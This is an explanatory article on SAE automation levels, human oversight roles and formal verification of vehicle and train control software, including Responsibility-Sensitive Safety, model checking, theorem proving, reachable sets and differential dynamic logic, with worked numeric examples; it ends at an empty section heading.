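# Formal verification, human supervision and legal limits on autonomy in transport and infrastructure

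## What levels of autonomy, formal proof and human supervision mean

In transport and infrastructure, autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a task without a person deciding each step. A driverless taxi has much more of it than adaptive cruise control. Airliner autopilots, driverless metros and emergency reactor shutdown systems also have it, each for a narrower job than the taxi's. Engineers and regulators use formal verification, human supervision and law to keep such machines safe. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of the machine meets a stated requirement. Human supervisors approve, watch or correct what the machine does, and the law determines where it may operate and what evidence is required to allow it.

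### Who watches, who acts, who takes over

A level of automation specifies which driving tasks the person does and which the machine does. These tasks include staying in lane, keeping a gap, slowing when the car in front slows, and keeping the car safe if a tyre bursts or the road ahead is closed. The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers, better known as J3016.

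At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. Ordinary cruise control still counts as Level 0, because it holds its speed whatever the car in front does. So does automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. Adaptive cruise control, which slows with the car ahead, is Level 1. The driver still steers, watches, and brakes if the gap starts to close in a bend. At Level 2 the system also steers. The driver may then have little to do with hands or feet but must keep watching, because the system cannot recognise some events.

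At Level 3, the system does all the driving, and the person behind the wheel may stop watching but must be able to notice and respond to an alert. If the car meets a crash scene it cannot get around, it issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. At Level 4, nobody has to take over because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so someone asleep in the driver's seat counts as a passenger. Level 5 removes Level 4's restrictions on place and weather.

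| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
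| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could go |

People often confuse Levels 3 and 4. An online glossary, *Driving Automation Definitions*, distinguishes them by why you must drive when prompted, which is to stay safe at Level 3 and only to reach your destination at Level 4.

The maker assigns a level to express what it intended a feature to do, and no test can establish that level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, on paper, the person who will take over, and a Level 4 prototype with a test driver aboard is still Level 4. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. A higher level is not necessarily harder to achieve. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on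 an open road in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews critics' objections to the scale, but the scale remains the common vocabulary. The glossary calls a level, together with the conditions it applies to, a promise that the developer makes to the public. That seems the right way to treat it, because someone still has to show that the developer's claim is true.

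Most of the automation that drivers can buy today is Level 2. In China, its penetration in passenger vehicles has reached 70.5 per cent, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Level 3 has fared worse. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported in April that BMW was discontinuing its Level 3 system in that year's new 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably drop its own from two models. High cost, weak demand and slow regulation contributed, as did liability, which passes to the manufacturer when the driver is allowed to look away.

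### Operating conditions, fallback and the safe stop

A system's operating conditions (its "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather, hours and other circumstances for which its maker designed it. Until recently, the German systems described above worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Operating conditions can be very narrow, as in the SAE standard's example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. You learn little from a system's level unless you also know its operating conditions, since "Level 4" covers both a parking feature and a city taxi.

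The boundary of the permitted zone usually depends on conditions that change as the car moves, rather than on a fixed location. Suppose a car following another needs visible lane markings and reaches a stretch where they have worn away. It can briefly use its digital map and track the car in front instead. If the markings do not return, it must stop relying on these substitutes, and a Level 3 system will then alert the person.

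The fallback is the response when a system fails or leaves its operating conditions. At Levels 1 to 3 a person performs it, usually by driving on. At Levels 4 and 5 the machine performs it, ending in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car on the motorway might pull on to the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. If no shoulder is free, it might stop in the lane, which the definition allows but which is plainly not very safe on a fast road. "Minimal" means the least risk available at that moment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the drafters of new United Nations rules for automated driving have preferred "mitigated risk condition", which is arguably a more accurate term.

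Some Level 3 cars can also stop themselves if the person ignores the alert, but a Level 4 system must be able to stop safely whenever it needs to. A car that can do so only where there is an empty shoulder is still Level 3, because it relies on the person everywhere else.

### What a proof adds to a test

Suppose a carmaker wants to know that its car can always stop within 110 metres from any speed up to 130 km/h, in case the car in front swerves away and reveals a stationary lorry. A test driver brakes from 100 km/h and stops in 64 metres, which shows only that the car can stop in time from that speed, on that road, on that day. More runs would cover more speeds, but there would always be untested speeds between them. Edsger Dijkstra made the general point in 1969 when he said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", a line that *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous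 Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes.

Unlike a test, which covers one run, a proof covers every run that its model allows. It can do this for speed by treating it as a variable. If the brakes slow the car at a steady 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at *v* metres per second stops in *v*²/12 metres. This distance grows with *v*, so the top speed is the worst case. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the stopping distance is 109 metres. The car therefore stops within 109 metres from any speed up to 130 km/h, including speeds that nobody tested.

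Real systems are much too complicated to verify with simple algebra, so software does most of the verification. The most common technique is model checking, in which a program explores the states that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the requirement. Azaiez and colleagues found model checking in 130 of the 181 papers they reviewed on robots and autonomous vehicles. Only 31 of the 181 applied formal methods to a component built with machine learning or a similar technique, though the number of such papers has been rising since 2018.

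Every proof rests on a model, a specification and some assumptions about the world. In the braking example the model is the formula, which has the brakes biting at once. The specification is "stop within 110 metres". The assumptions are that the car never exceeds 130 km/h and that the road has enough grip for the braking. Any of them can be wrong while the algebra stays right:

- If the brakes take half a second to bite, the car covers another 18 metres first and needs 127 in all. The model was too simple.
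- If rain cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 163 metres. An assumption has failed.
- If the sensors cannot make out the lorry until it is 80 metres away, stopping within 110 is no help. The maker proved the wrong specification.

(A usable safe-distance rule also has to allow for how hard the car in front can brake.)

This is why proof does not make testing redundant. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot, and the braking example supports this. But only measurement can show whether the example's figure of 6 metres per second squared is true of real tyres on real roads. The car's surroundings are harder to model than its tyres' grip, because the behaviour of other drivers cannot be reduced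 to one number. Azaiez and colleagues list the changing environment among the main obstacles to formal methods in this field, because it is so hard to capture every interaction in a model.

### The jobs people do

Designers often assign a person to handle what a proof doesn't cover. This "human oversight" can mean several different jobs. A human in the loop must approve or perform an action before it takes effect, so the system waits if the person does nothing. A human on the loop watches and can step in, but the system acts by itself and continues if the person does nothing.

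Two further jobs are done from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice while the vehicle controls its own motion. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. The same four jobs also exist outside cars, though they match less closely. In the last two rows below, the cockpit is a ground station.

| Job | Car | Cockpit | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it | A collision-avoidance system calls for a climb, and the pilot flies it | Software recommends re-routing power, and a grid operator gives the order |
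| Human on the loop | A driver watches a Level 2 system steer and brake | Pilots watch the autopilot land the aircraft, ready to disconnect it | Operators watch software adjust power stations every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency |
| Remote assistance | A worker looks through a stopped car's cameras, sees that the obstacle is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed | An operator sends a new waypoint to a drone that flies itself | A metro controller checks the cameras and clears a driverless train to move off |
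| Remote driving | A worker steers a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard | A pilot flies an uncrewed aircraft with stick and throttle | An operator opens a circuit breaker at an unstaffed substation |

The Level 3 user fits none of these rows well. The user does not approve or watch anything but must be driving within seconds of an alert, so the role is closer to being on call.

The line between assistance and driving matters because a company can be vague about it. If a supposedly Level 4 car sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, it is a Level 3 car by the SAE definitions. A proposal for guidance on the UN rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would draw the line in much the same place by allowing remote staff to support tactical decisions while the system continues to perform the whole driving task.

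Legal vocabulary is less settled. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, a "driver" in the new UN rules is always human, whereas the American road-safety regulator treated the self-driving system as the driver when it interpreted its own standards for Google in 2016. Florida's traffic code treats the system as the "operator" when it is engaged. A statute may use these words differently from engineers, so its definitions are worth checking.

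### The order of the work

Making such a system safe, and showing that it is safe, has a natural order. Someone writes the safety rule precisely enough for a proof, and engineers prove what they can. They add a monitor for the parts they cannot prove, give people a role they can perform, gather the evidence and apply for permission. In practice these steps overlap, as the wet road example shows.

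The proof assumed good grip, so it no longer applies in rain. A monitor could detect rain and slow the car to 100 km/h, at which it can stop in about 96 metres on the wet surface and again meet the 110-metre requirement. The system could instead alert the person, but if taking over takes five seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels 180 metres in that time, further than its whole stopping distance in the wet. A person can therefore deal with rain that sets in gradually, given enough warning, but cannot react to the lorry in time. A regulator might accept the monitor, forbid the system in rain or cap its speed. Either restriction would change the proof's assumptions, and the engineers would have to revisit it.

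Regulators set much broader criteria than a stopping distance. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must demonstrate that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs notes that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The rules are not yet in force, and member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires driving at least as safe as that of a competent and attentive human, Global Times reports. A proof tool can check such requirements only after someone has translated words like "unreasonable" and "competent" into speeds, distances and times.

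## Writing a safety rule that can be proved

No car on a public road can meet the requirement "do not crash". A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has others ahead, behind and on both sides, and if one of them steers into it, its software can do nothing to prevent the collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, concluded that a car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident only if it stays in the car park. The three, who worked at the Israeli driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed an achievable requirement that a car never cause an accident and that it leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes. They called their mathematical version of this requirement Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

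RSS draws on the law of negligence, which requires drivers to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on what a driver may assume about others. For example, drivers do not assume that every oncoming car is about to swerve. RSS turns such assumptions into numbers to apply five principles: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; do not take right of way that others have not given; be careful where you cannot see far; and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

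### The following distance, term by term

The principle against hitting someone from behind is the easiest to turn into a formula. When two cars are in the same lane, the rear car must keep enough distance that it can always stop without hitting the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as anyone may expect, while the rear car accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only as hard as its maker has promised.

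Call the rear car's speed *v* and the front car's *w*. The rear car takes a time *t* to react, accelerates at up to *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at *B* at most. The gap then has four parts:

- While reacting, the rear car travels *vt* at the speed it already had.
- Its acceleration adds ½*at*² and raises its speed to *v* + *at*.
- Braking from that speed at the gentlest promised rate takes (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*).
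- The front car also moves while it brakes, by *w*²/(2*B*), and the rear car can use that room.

The minimum safe distance is therefore

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

| Part of the gap | Reaction of 0.5 s | Reaction of 1 s |
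|---|---|---|
| Travel while reacting | 15.0 m | 30.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.4 m | 1.5 m |
| Rear car's braking | 99.2 m | 108.9 m |
| Front car's braking | −56.3 m | −56.3 m |
| Safe distance | about 58 m | about 84 m |

Half a second of extra reaction time adds 26 metres. The car covers 15 of them during that half second, and the other 11 arise because it has had longer to speed up.

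The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it needs an argument that they cannot touch earlier. Hasuo (2022) argues in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that if the front car's hardest braking exceeds the rear car's promised braking, the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Without that condition, a fast rear car with strong brakes could hit a slower front car partway through the manoeuvre, even if the calculated stopping points were in the right order.

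### A condition and a response

A safe distance protects people only if the car responds when the gap gets too small, so RSS pairs each condition with a "proper response". When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its reaction time. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too small.

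According to the lemma that links the two, the response is free of collisions if the condition holds when the response begins and other road users stay within their assumed limits. The car therefore does not need to predict what the driver ahead will do. Hasuo, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, emphasises that it can assess future safety by checking present speeds and positions.

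The proof extends to a whole journey by induction. The car sets off with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the response begins at that moment. By the lemma, there is no collision before the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies from there.

When several cars are nearby, the software can work out the limit that each one places on acceleration and obey the strictest. This works only because the responses never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors note that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car caught between two others might have to accelerate and brake at once. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Without the sideways condition,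 a car would brake whenever another overtook it in the next lane.

### Who chooses the constants

The lemma is true for any constants, so the proof can't be used to choose them, but they affect the minimum gap between cars and therefore the traffic flow. The table below changes one figure at a time in the half-second example. Its traffic flows assume that all cars are five metres long and keep exactly the minimum gap.

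| Change to the example | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 m | 1,700 |
| Reaction takes 1 s | 84 m | 1,200 |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 70 m | 1,450 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 115 m | 900 |
| Rear car promises at least 8 m/s² | 21 m | 4,100 |

A pessimistic assumption about the front car's braking makes the rule safer but nearly halves the capacity of the road. An optimistic assumption can allow a collision even when the rear car follows the rule. If the rear car keeps a 58-metre gap and the front car brakes harder than assumed, at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 38 km/h.

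A maker can use the values in the last row of the table only if its car can meet them on every road where it drives. The safe gap depends on the difference in braking between the two cars. On a wet road, a car with worn tyres might manage 4 m/s² behind one that manages 6, and it would need a gap of 64 metres. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies on recorded driving which found that constants fitted to average human behaviour may be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones. Hasuo quotes one published set of constants with a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds but braking of 4 m/s², which gives 70 metres at these speeds. Mobileye's researchers argued in *Vision Zero* (2019) that a variant of RSS could also protect human drivers without reducing the flow of traffic. By the arithmetic above, doing both depends on quick reactions and firm braking.

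Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted regulators to set the constants, because these define what each driver may assume about everyone else. They allowed for different values for robots and people, and for wet or icy roads. The engineering association IEEE did part of this work in IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on "assumptions in safety-related models for automated driving systems". It standardises the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard they may brake, but does not require RSS or any other formula. A claim that a car "complies with RSS" therefore means little unless the maker states the values it used.

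### What the machine-checked proofs cover

The 2017 proof was written for human readers, who can miss errors in such proofs. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) rebuilt it in a form that a theorem prover could check. Their argument uses a condition that stays true throughout the drive: if both cars started braking now, the rear one at its gentlest promised rate and the front one at its hardest, the rear car would stop behind the front car. They proved that no permitted control decision can make this condition false. The prover could not finish the algebra unaided in reasonable time, so they broke it into smaller lemmas.

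They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that at any shorter distance some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. A smaller gap therefore requires different constants or a different response. A second pair of proofs covers cars that approach each other head-on in one lane, where both must brake.

To reach this result, Strauss and Mitsch assumed that lanes can be straightened into a simple coordinate system and that cars accelerate exactly as commanded, with no tyre friction in the model. They left sideways movement unsolved. The two lengthwise cases stay separate because a car must stop before it reverses, but a car can drift left and then right without stopping.

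The published paper also contains a misprint. Its formula gives the extra travel from accelerating as ½*a* instead of ½*at*². An engineer who copied it would get a gap about a metre too long for a half-second reaction and 4.5 metres too short for a two-second one. The error is probably only typographical, since the theorem would be false for long reactions if the prover had used the misprinted formula. But the proof covers only the formula in the prover's file, so someone still has to check that the car runs the same one.

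Junctions need their own safety rules. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) report an earlier finding that a simulated car behaved dangerously at an intersection even with an RSS software library guarding it. The library was essentially applying the rule for following another car. Haydon and colleagues instead studied a car turning right across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the left. They fixed the car's response as braking as hard as possible, then used software to work backwards from the collisions to find a condition under which that response is safe.

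They then tested the condition in 23,328 simulations, combining 2,916 starting situations with eight behaviours of the oncoming car. None of the 2,296 situations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that failed it, 558 led to a collision under at least one behaviour and 62 were false alarms, so the rule is not much stricter than it needs to be. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the simulated drivers obeyed the same assumptions as the proof. Only two cars mattered, both kept to their lanes, and the oncoming driver started braking 0.3 seconds after seeing the turning car in the way, which is faster than most people react.

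### Traffic law as formulas

A car must also obey the traffic code, which lawmakers wrote for people. German law generally requires the distance to the vehicle ahead to be "large enough" to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks the decisions of a language model that drives a car, uses a published formula for this duty. It matches the RSS formula but leaves out any acceleration during the reaction time. With the figures above, it gives 49 metres and RSS gives 58. Both are reasonable readings of the statute and a prover would accept either, so choosing between them is a legal judgement.

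A distance formula covers one instant, while many traffic rules concern the order of events. Researchers write these in temporal logic, which adds to "and", "or", "not" and "if" a few operators about time:

- *Always*: at every moment, if a car is directly ahead, the gap is at least the safe distance.
- *Next*: while someone is overtaking you, your speed at the next time step is no higher than it is now.
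- *Until*: after overtaking, stay in the outer lane until there is a safe distance to the car you have passed.
- *Eventually*: a car that has stopped at a junction moves off at some point.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses the German rules for dual carriageways in the standard form "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds". Exceptions go into the premise. For example, German law bans overtaking on the right except in dense traffic, in an acceleration lane or where lanes diverge, so the formula is "always, if none of these exceptions applies, do not pass on the right".

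Writing traffic rules as formulas exposes gaps in the law. Drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, which the courts have defined for lorries as 10 km/h faster. Esterle and his co-authors found no figure for cars, so they used the one for lorries. They also found that two rules contradict each other. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time, and the code does not state that this is an exception. A planner that had to satisfy both formulas could have no lawful move. For *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues had to draw on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions as well as the German code, because no single text contains the whole rule.

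One remedy for vague words is to write two formulas. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), legal experts interpreted "generally" and "large enough" in the German distance rule. They could define the distance only in part, because road surface, tyres, weather and temperature all affect stopping. The resulting method uses one formula that is true only when the driver has certainly complied and another that is true only when the driver has certainly broken the rule. Cases in between stay undecided, which seems more honest than false precision. A planner can aim to satisfy the first formula, and an investigator can check the second.

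A plain formula is either true or false, so a car half a metre too close fails it just as one 30 metres too close does. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) measures by how much a trajectory meets or misses each rule. Once the legal requirement is met, its planner can optimise for speed or comfort rather than maximise the margin.

*TR2MTL* (2024) showed that language models can do some of the translation, using a version of temporal logic that includes clock times. In one example, a rule against driving too fast to react to traffic regulations becomes an instruction to keep to a "braking speed limit". That may well be what the rule's author meant, but any translator, human or machine, has to choose a meaning where the law leaves it open, and somebody with legal authority should check the choice.

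### Where a correct proof can still fail

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* promises that a car under RSS "will never cause an accident", but RSS is a rule for assigning blame, and the passengers of a blameless car can still be hurt. In the 38 km/h crash above, the front car broke the assumed limit, so the rear car would not be to blame under RSS. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes the opposite objection, that RSS may blame a car for departing from its proper response even when doing so helped other road users.

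Mobileye's answer is the fifth principle. According to its *responsibility sensitive safety* page, if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must swerve into the next lane, even against the lane rules, provided that it causes no other collision. The principle also matters in the braking example, where the rear car would have stopped with 26 metres to spare if it had braked at 8 m/s² instead of the promised 5. A maker should therefore treat the promised braking as a minimum and exceed it whenever that prevents a crash. The weakness of this reply is that nobody has defined the five principles formally, so, as Hasuo concedes, the argument that a response respects them is not strictly a theorem.

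Other road users also break the limits that the lemma assumes. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a three-second following rule to traffic recorded in the United States and found that drivers violated it by about 10 per cent on average. Drivers on a busy motorway may also pull into a 58-metre gap. If a car cuts in 25 metres ahead, the condition fails at once, and the lemma guarantees nothing until the gap has recovered. In that case, RSS requires the car behind to brake and assigns the blame to the driver who cut in.

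Haydon and colleagues reply that the assumed rules are mild enough for law and custom to enforce, as with the rule that pedestrians should not jump on to a motorway. That example is persuasive, but the argument is much less so for tailgating. A better answer is to prove what happens after an assumption fails. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) did this in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* for a car that has to pull over at a chosen spot. They proved that their main rule guarantees both safety and arrival if the surrounding cars hold a constant speed. If one of them does not, the car falls back on the ordinary RSS distance rule, which they proved keeps it safe but does not guarantee that it reaches the spot. The fallback still assumes a limit on how hard other cars brake, so it only partly solves the problem.

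The rule does not cover perception errors. Its formula takes speeds and positions as given, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the sensors miss the car ahead, the car cannot guarantee even the first principle. If the software overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated gap is nearly 4 metres too short. A margin can cover an error that small, but not a failure to detect the car at all. To guard against missed detections, Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues rely on redundancy, with at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. That claim needs evidence from data, because the safety lemma does not address it.

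The list of rules may also be incomplete, as with the stationary lorry in the previous section. A car that keeps 58 metres behind another satisfies the rule on following distance, but if the front car swerves away to reveal the lorry, the safe distance jumps to 115 metres. The principle about limited visibility is meant for such situations, but someone has to turn it into a separate condition and response. Hasuo acknowledges that the number of driving scenarios is huge and that each rule takes real work to prove, but replies that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow, and that a run-time monitor can enforce the existing rules while others are missing. In scenarios that no rule covers, the car has only its ordinary software, so a maker who claims a proof of safety should also list the scenarios that the proof covers.

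## Proving control software and vehicle motion

After proving the following-distance rule, engineers still have to prove that a car's software obeys it and that the car moves as the software commands. The four main methods are model checking, theorem proving, reachable-set computation and differential dynamic logic. All four suit software written as explicit instructions, but learned networks need other techniques. Most of the examples below concern a driverless train pulling into a station.

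### Model checking

A train's doors must never be open while it moves. Suppose two programs run at the same time on the train's computer. The door program checks that the train has stopped, then opens the doors. The drive program checks that the doors are closed, then starts the motor. Each program looks safe by itself.

A model checker needs a finite model and a requirement. In this model each program is idle, has checked or has acted, which makes nine combinations, and the requirement is that the two programs must never both have acted. The checker starts with both idle and follows every possible next step until it finds no new combinations. It reaches the forbidden one and returns the steps that lead there:

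1. The door program checks that the train has stopped.
2. The drive program checks that the doors are closed.
3. The doors open.
4. The train starts.

A tester would see this only if the second check fell in the brief moment between the first check and the opening of the doors. The usual repair is a lock that only one program can hold at a time. Each program holds it from its check until its action is over. With the lock in place, the checker finds five reachable combinations, none of them forbidden, which proves that this model meets the requirement.

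NASA engineers found faults of this kind in Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998 with software that could plan and carry out its own activities. They used a model checker called SPIN on the module that executed the plans. It exposed five unknown errors, one of them a major design flaw, according to *Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites* (2014). The developers thought testing would have missed them, according to Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on proof for medical devices. But the engineers had checked a simplified model of one module, and a fault of the same kind, in code they had not modelled, later halted the autonomous software in flight.

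Simplifying was hard to avoid. Twenty programs with three positions each have about 3.5 billion combinations of positions, and a real program also stores numbers, which increase the total further.

### Theorem proving

A model checker can examine three trains on ten sections of track, but the result does not cover a fourth train. Theorem proving can cover any number of trains, usually with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. For example, if trains may enter only empty sections, the invariant is that no section holds two trains. A move keeps this true because the train enters an empty section. So if the invariant is true at the start, it is always true, however many trains and sections there are.

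The prover checks each step of this argument, but someone usually has to find the invariant, and the obvious one is often too weak. For example, a train crossing a boundary occupies two sections at once, so the software must keep the rear section marked as occupied until the last carriage has left. The invariant must also state that every section marked empty is in fact empty. When a proof attempt fails, engineers often cannot tell at first whether the claim is false or the argument is incomplete.

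The developers of the driverless Paris Metro line 14 used the B method, which makes proof part of writing the program. Engineers begin with an abstract description and its invariant. They replace it in stages with more detailed versions, proving that each meets the requirements of the one before. The last version is simple enough for a tool to translate into ordinary code. Malhotra and colleagues report that proof entirely replaced unit testing, which exercises one piece of code at a time, and that the developers know of no faults since the line opened in October 1998.

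That record is impressive, but it comes from the developers and is relayed in a paper co-written by staff of a company that sells verification. The proof covered the logic of the safety software but not the brakes, the track sensors or the choice of requirements, so it could not replace tests of whole trains on the track.

Some proofs establish much less. Engineers analysed the software that moves the control surfaces of the Airbus A340 and A380 and showed that it is free of arithmetic and memory faults on every possible run. The proof does not rule out a badly designed response to the pilot. Another team completed about 150 proofs on the specification and 9,000 on the code of a system that advises crews whether a helicopter can land on a moving warship. They found that proof caught faults more efficiently than their testing did.

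### Reachable sets

Nobody knows a train's speed and braking exactly. Suppose a train is 55 metres from a signal, travelling at 19 to 20 m/s, and brakes at 4 to 5 m/s². Each simulation run tests one speed and one braking rate, but a reachable-set tool starts from the full range of both. It computes a region that contains every position and speed the train could have a moment later, then repeats the calculation from that region. Here the train stops after 36 to 50 metres, so no combination of values within these ranges takes it past the signal.

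The tool needs equations of motion, a range for every unknown and a time limit. The region it returns contains every possible state but usually some impossible ones too, so an overlap with the danger zone may be a false alarm. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on the same wet road, where both can brake at the same rate, somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s². If the rear driver reacts in half a second, a gap of 15 metres is enough, because both cars need the same distance to stop once they brake. A tool that does not account for the two rates being equal will combine the rear car's weakest braking with the front car's strongest and calculate a required gap of 52.5 metres.

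*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to several vehicles that make decisions. In its running example, a car on a two-lane road moves left to avoid a vehicle ahead. When sensor noise makes it unclear whether the car would change lane at a given moment, the tool follows both possibilities. It verified a scenario with seven vehicles and 37 driving modes in 90 seconds on a laptop. On scenarios with many vehicles, it was about ten times faster than a rival tool but produced looser regions. Such guarantees hold only up to the time limit and only if the noise stays within the assumed bounds.

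### Differential dynamic logic

Control software makes decisions at intervals, and the vehicle keeps moving in between, so a safe rule must account for the whole interval. Suppose a train is approaching a stop signal at 20 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 4 m/s², and its controller selects one or the other every tenth of a second. The train needs 50 metres to stop from that speed, but permitting acceleration whenever more than 50 metres remain would be unsafe. With 50.5 metres left, the train could accelerate for a tenth of a second and cover about 2 metres. It would then need 51 metres to stop but have only 48.5, so it would pass the signal by 2.5 metres. To prevent this, the controller must permit acceleration only with slightly more than 53 metres left.

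Differential dynamic logic expresses the decisions and the motion in one formula:

*start* → [(*control*; *motion*)\*] (*position* ≤ *signal*)

The star means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the statement after them holds on every possible run. (Angle brackets would mean that some run makes it true, which is useful for proving that a train can reach the platform at all.)

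The proof again needs an invariant, here that the distance left is at least the braking distance, *v*²/8. While the train brakes, both quantities shrink at *v* metres per second, so the train still has enough room to stop. This argument holds for any length of time and doesn't require solving the equations of motion, which is useful for vehicles whose equations have no neat solution.

Researchers have applied this logic to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X bases its advice on large tables that an optimiser computed in advance, so there is no readable set of rules to check. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues instead proved formulas for when each piece of advice is safe, then compared the formulas with the system's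 actual advice.

For example, suppose that two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height and must be 100 feet apart vertically by the time they are 500 feet apart horizontally. One pilot takes five seconds to respond to "climb", then pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft gains 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the alert, so an alert is unsafe if it comes less than about 10.6 seconds before the two aircraft are 500 feet apart horizontally.

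The comparison revealed cases where a development version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with the theorem. The proof covered the formulas, not the tables or the sensors. It assumed that the pilot follows the advice and that the other aircraft does not manoeuvre. Verifying the neural networks that replace such tables on drones requires the methods in the next section.

A recent application to cars had a similar gap between what could be proved and the software that runs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines the part of Autoware, an open-source self-driving platform, that steers a car along a planned path. The real controller was too complicated to prove correct, so Ishii used a simpler model that permits any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii proved that a car within those limits stays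 in a narrow band around its path and arrives at each target point at about the right speed. Ishii also proved that the car can always reach the target point if it is moving forwards and the point is ahead.

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks in two simulators, on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, to check whether the code stayed within the model's limits, but did not prove the code itself. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s.

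| Stretches of driving | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Within the model's limits, reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Within the model's limits, missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Outside the limits or the starting conditions | 16.2% | 22.7% |

The theorem predicts the zeros. It guarantees nothing for the last row, where the figures rise when the simulated physics becomes more realistic. The figures exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one that produced no records because planning or control had failed. The theorem also does not cover obstacles, so a car that accurately follows its planned path can still hit a parked lorry.

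### Choosing a method

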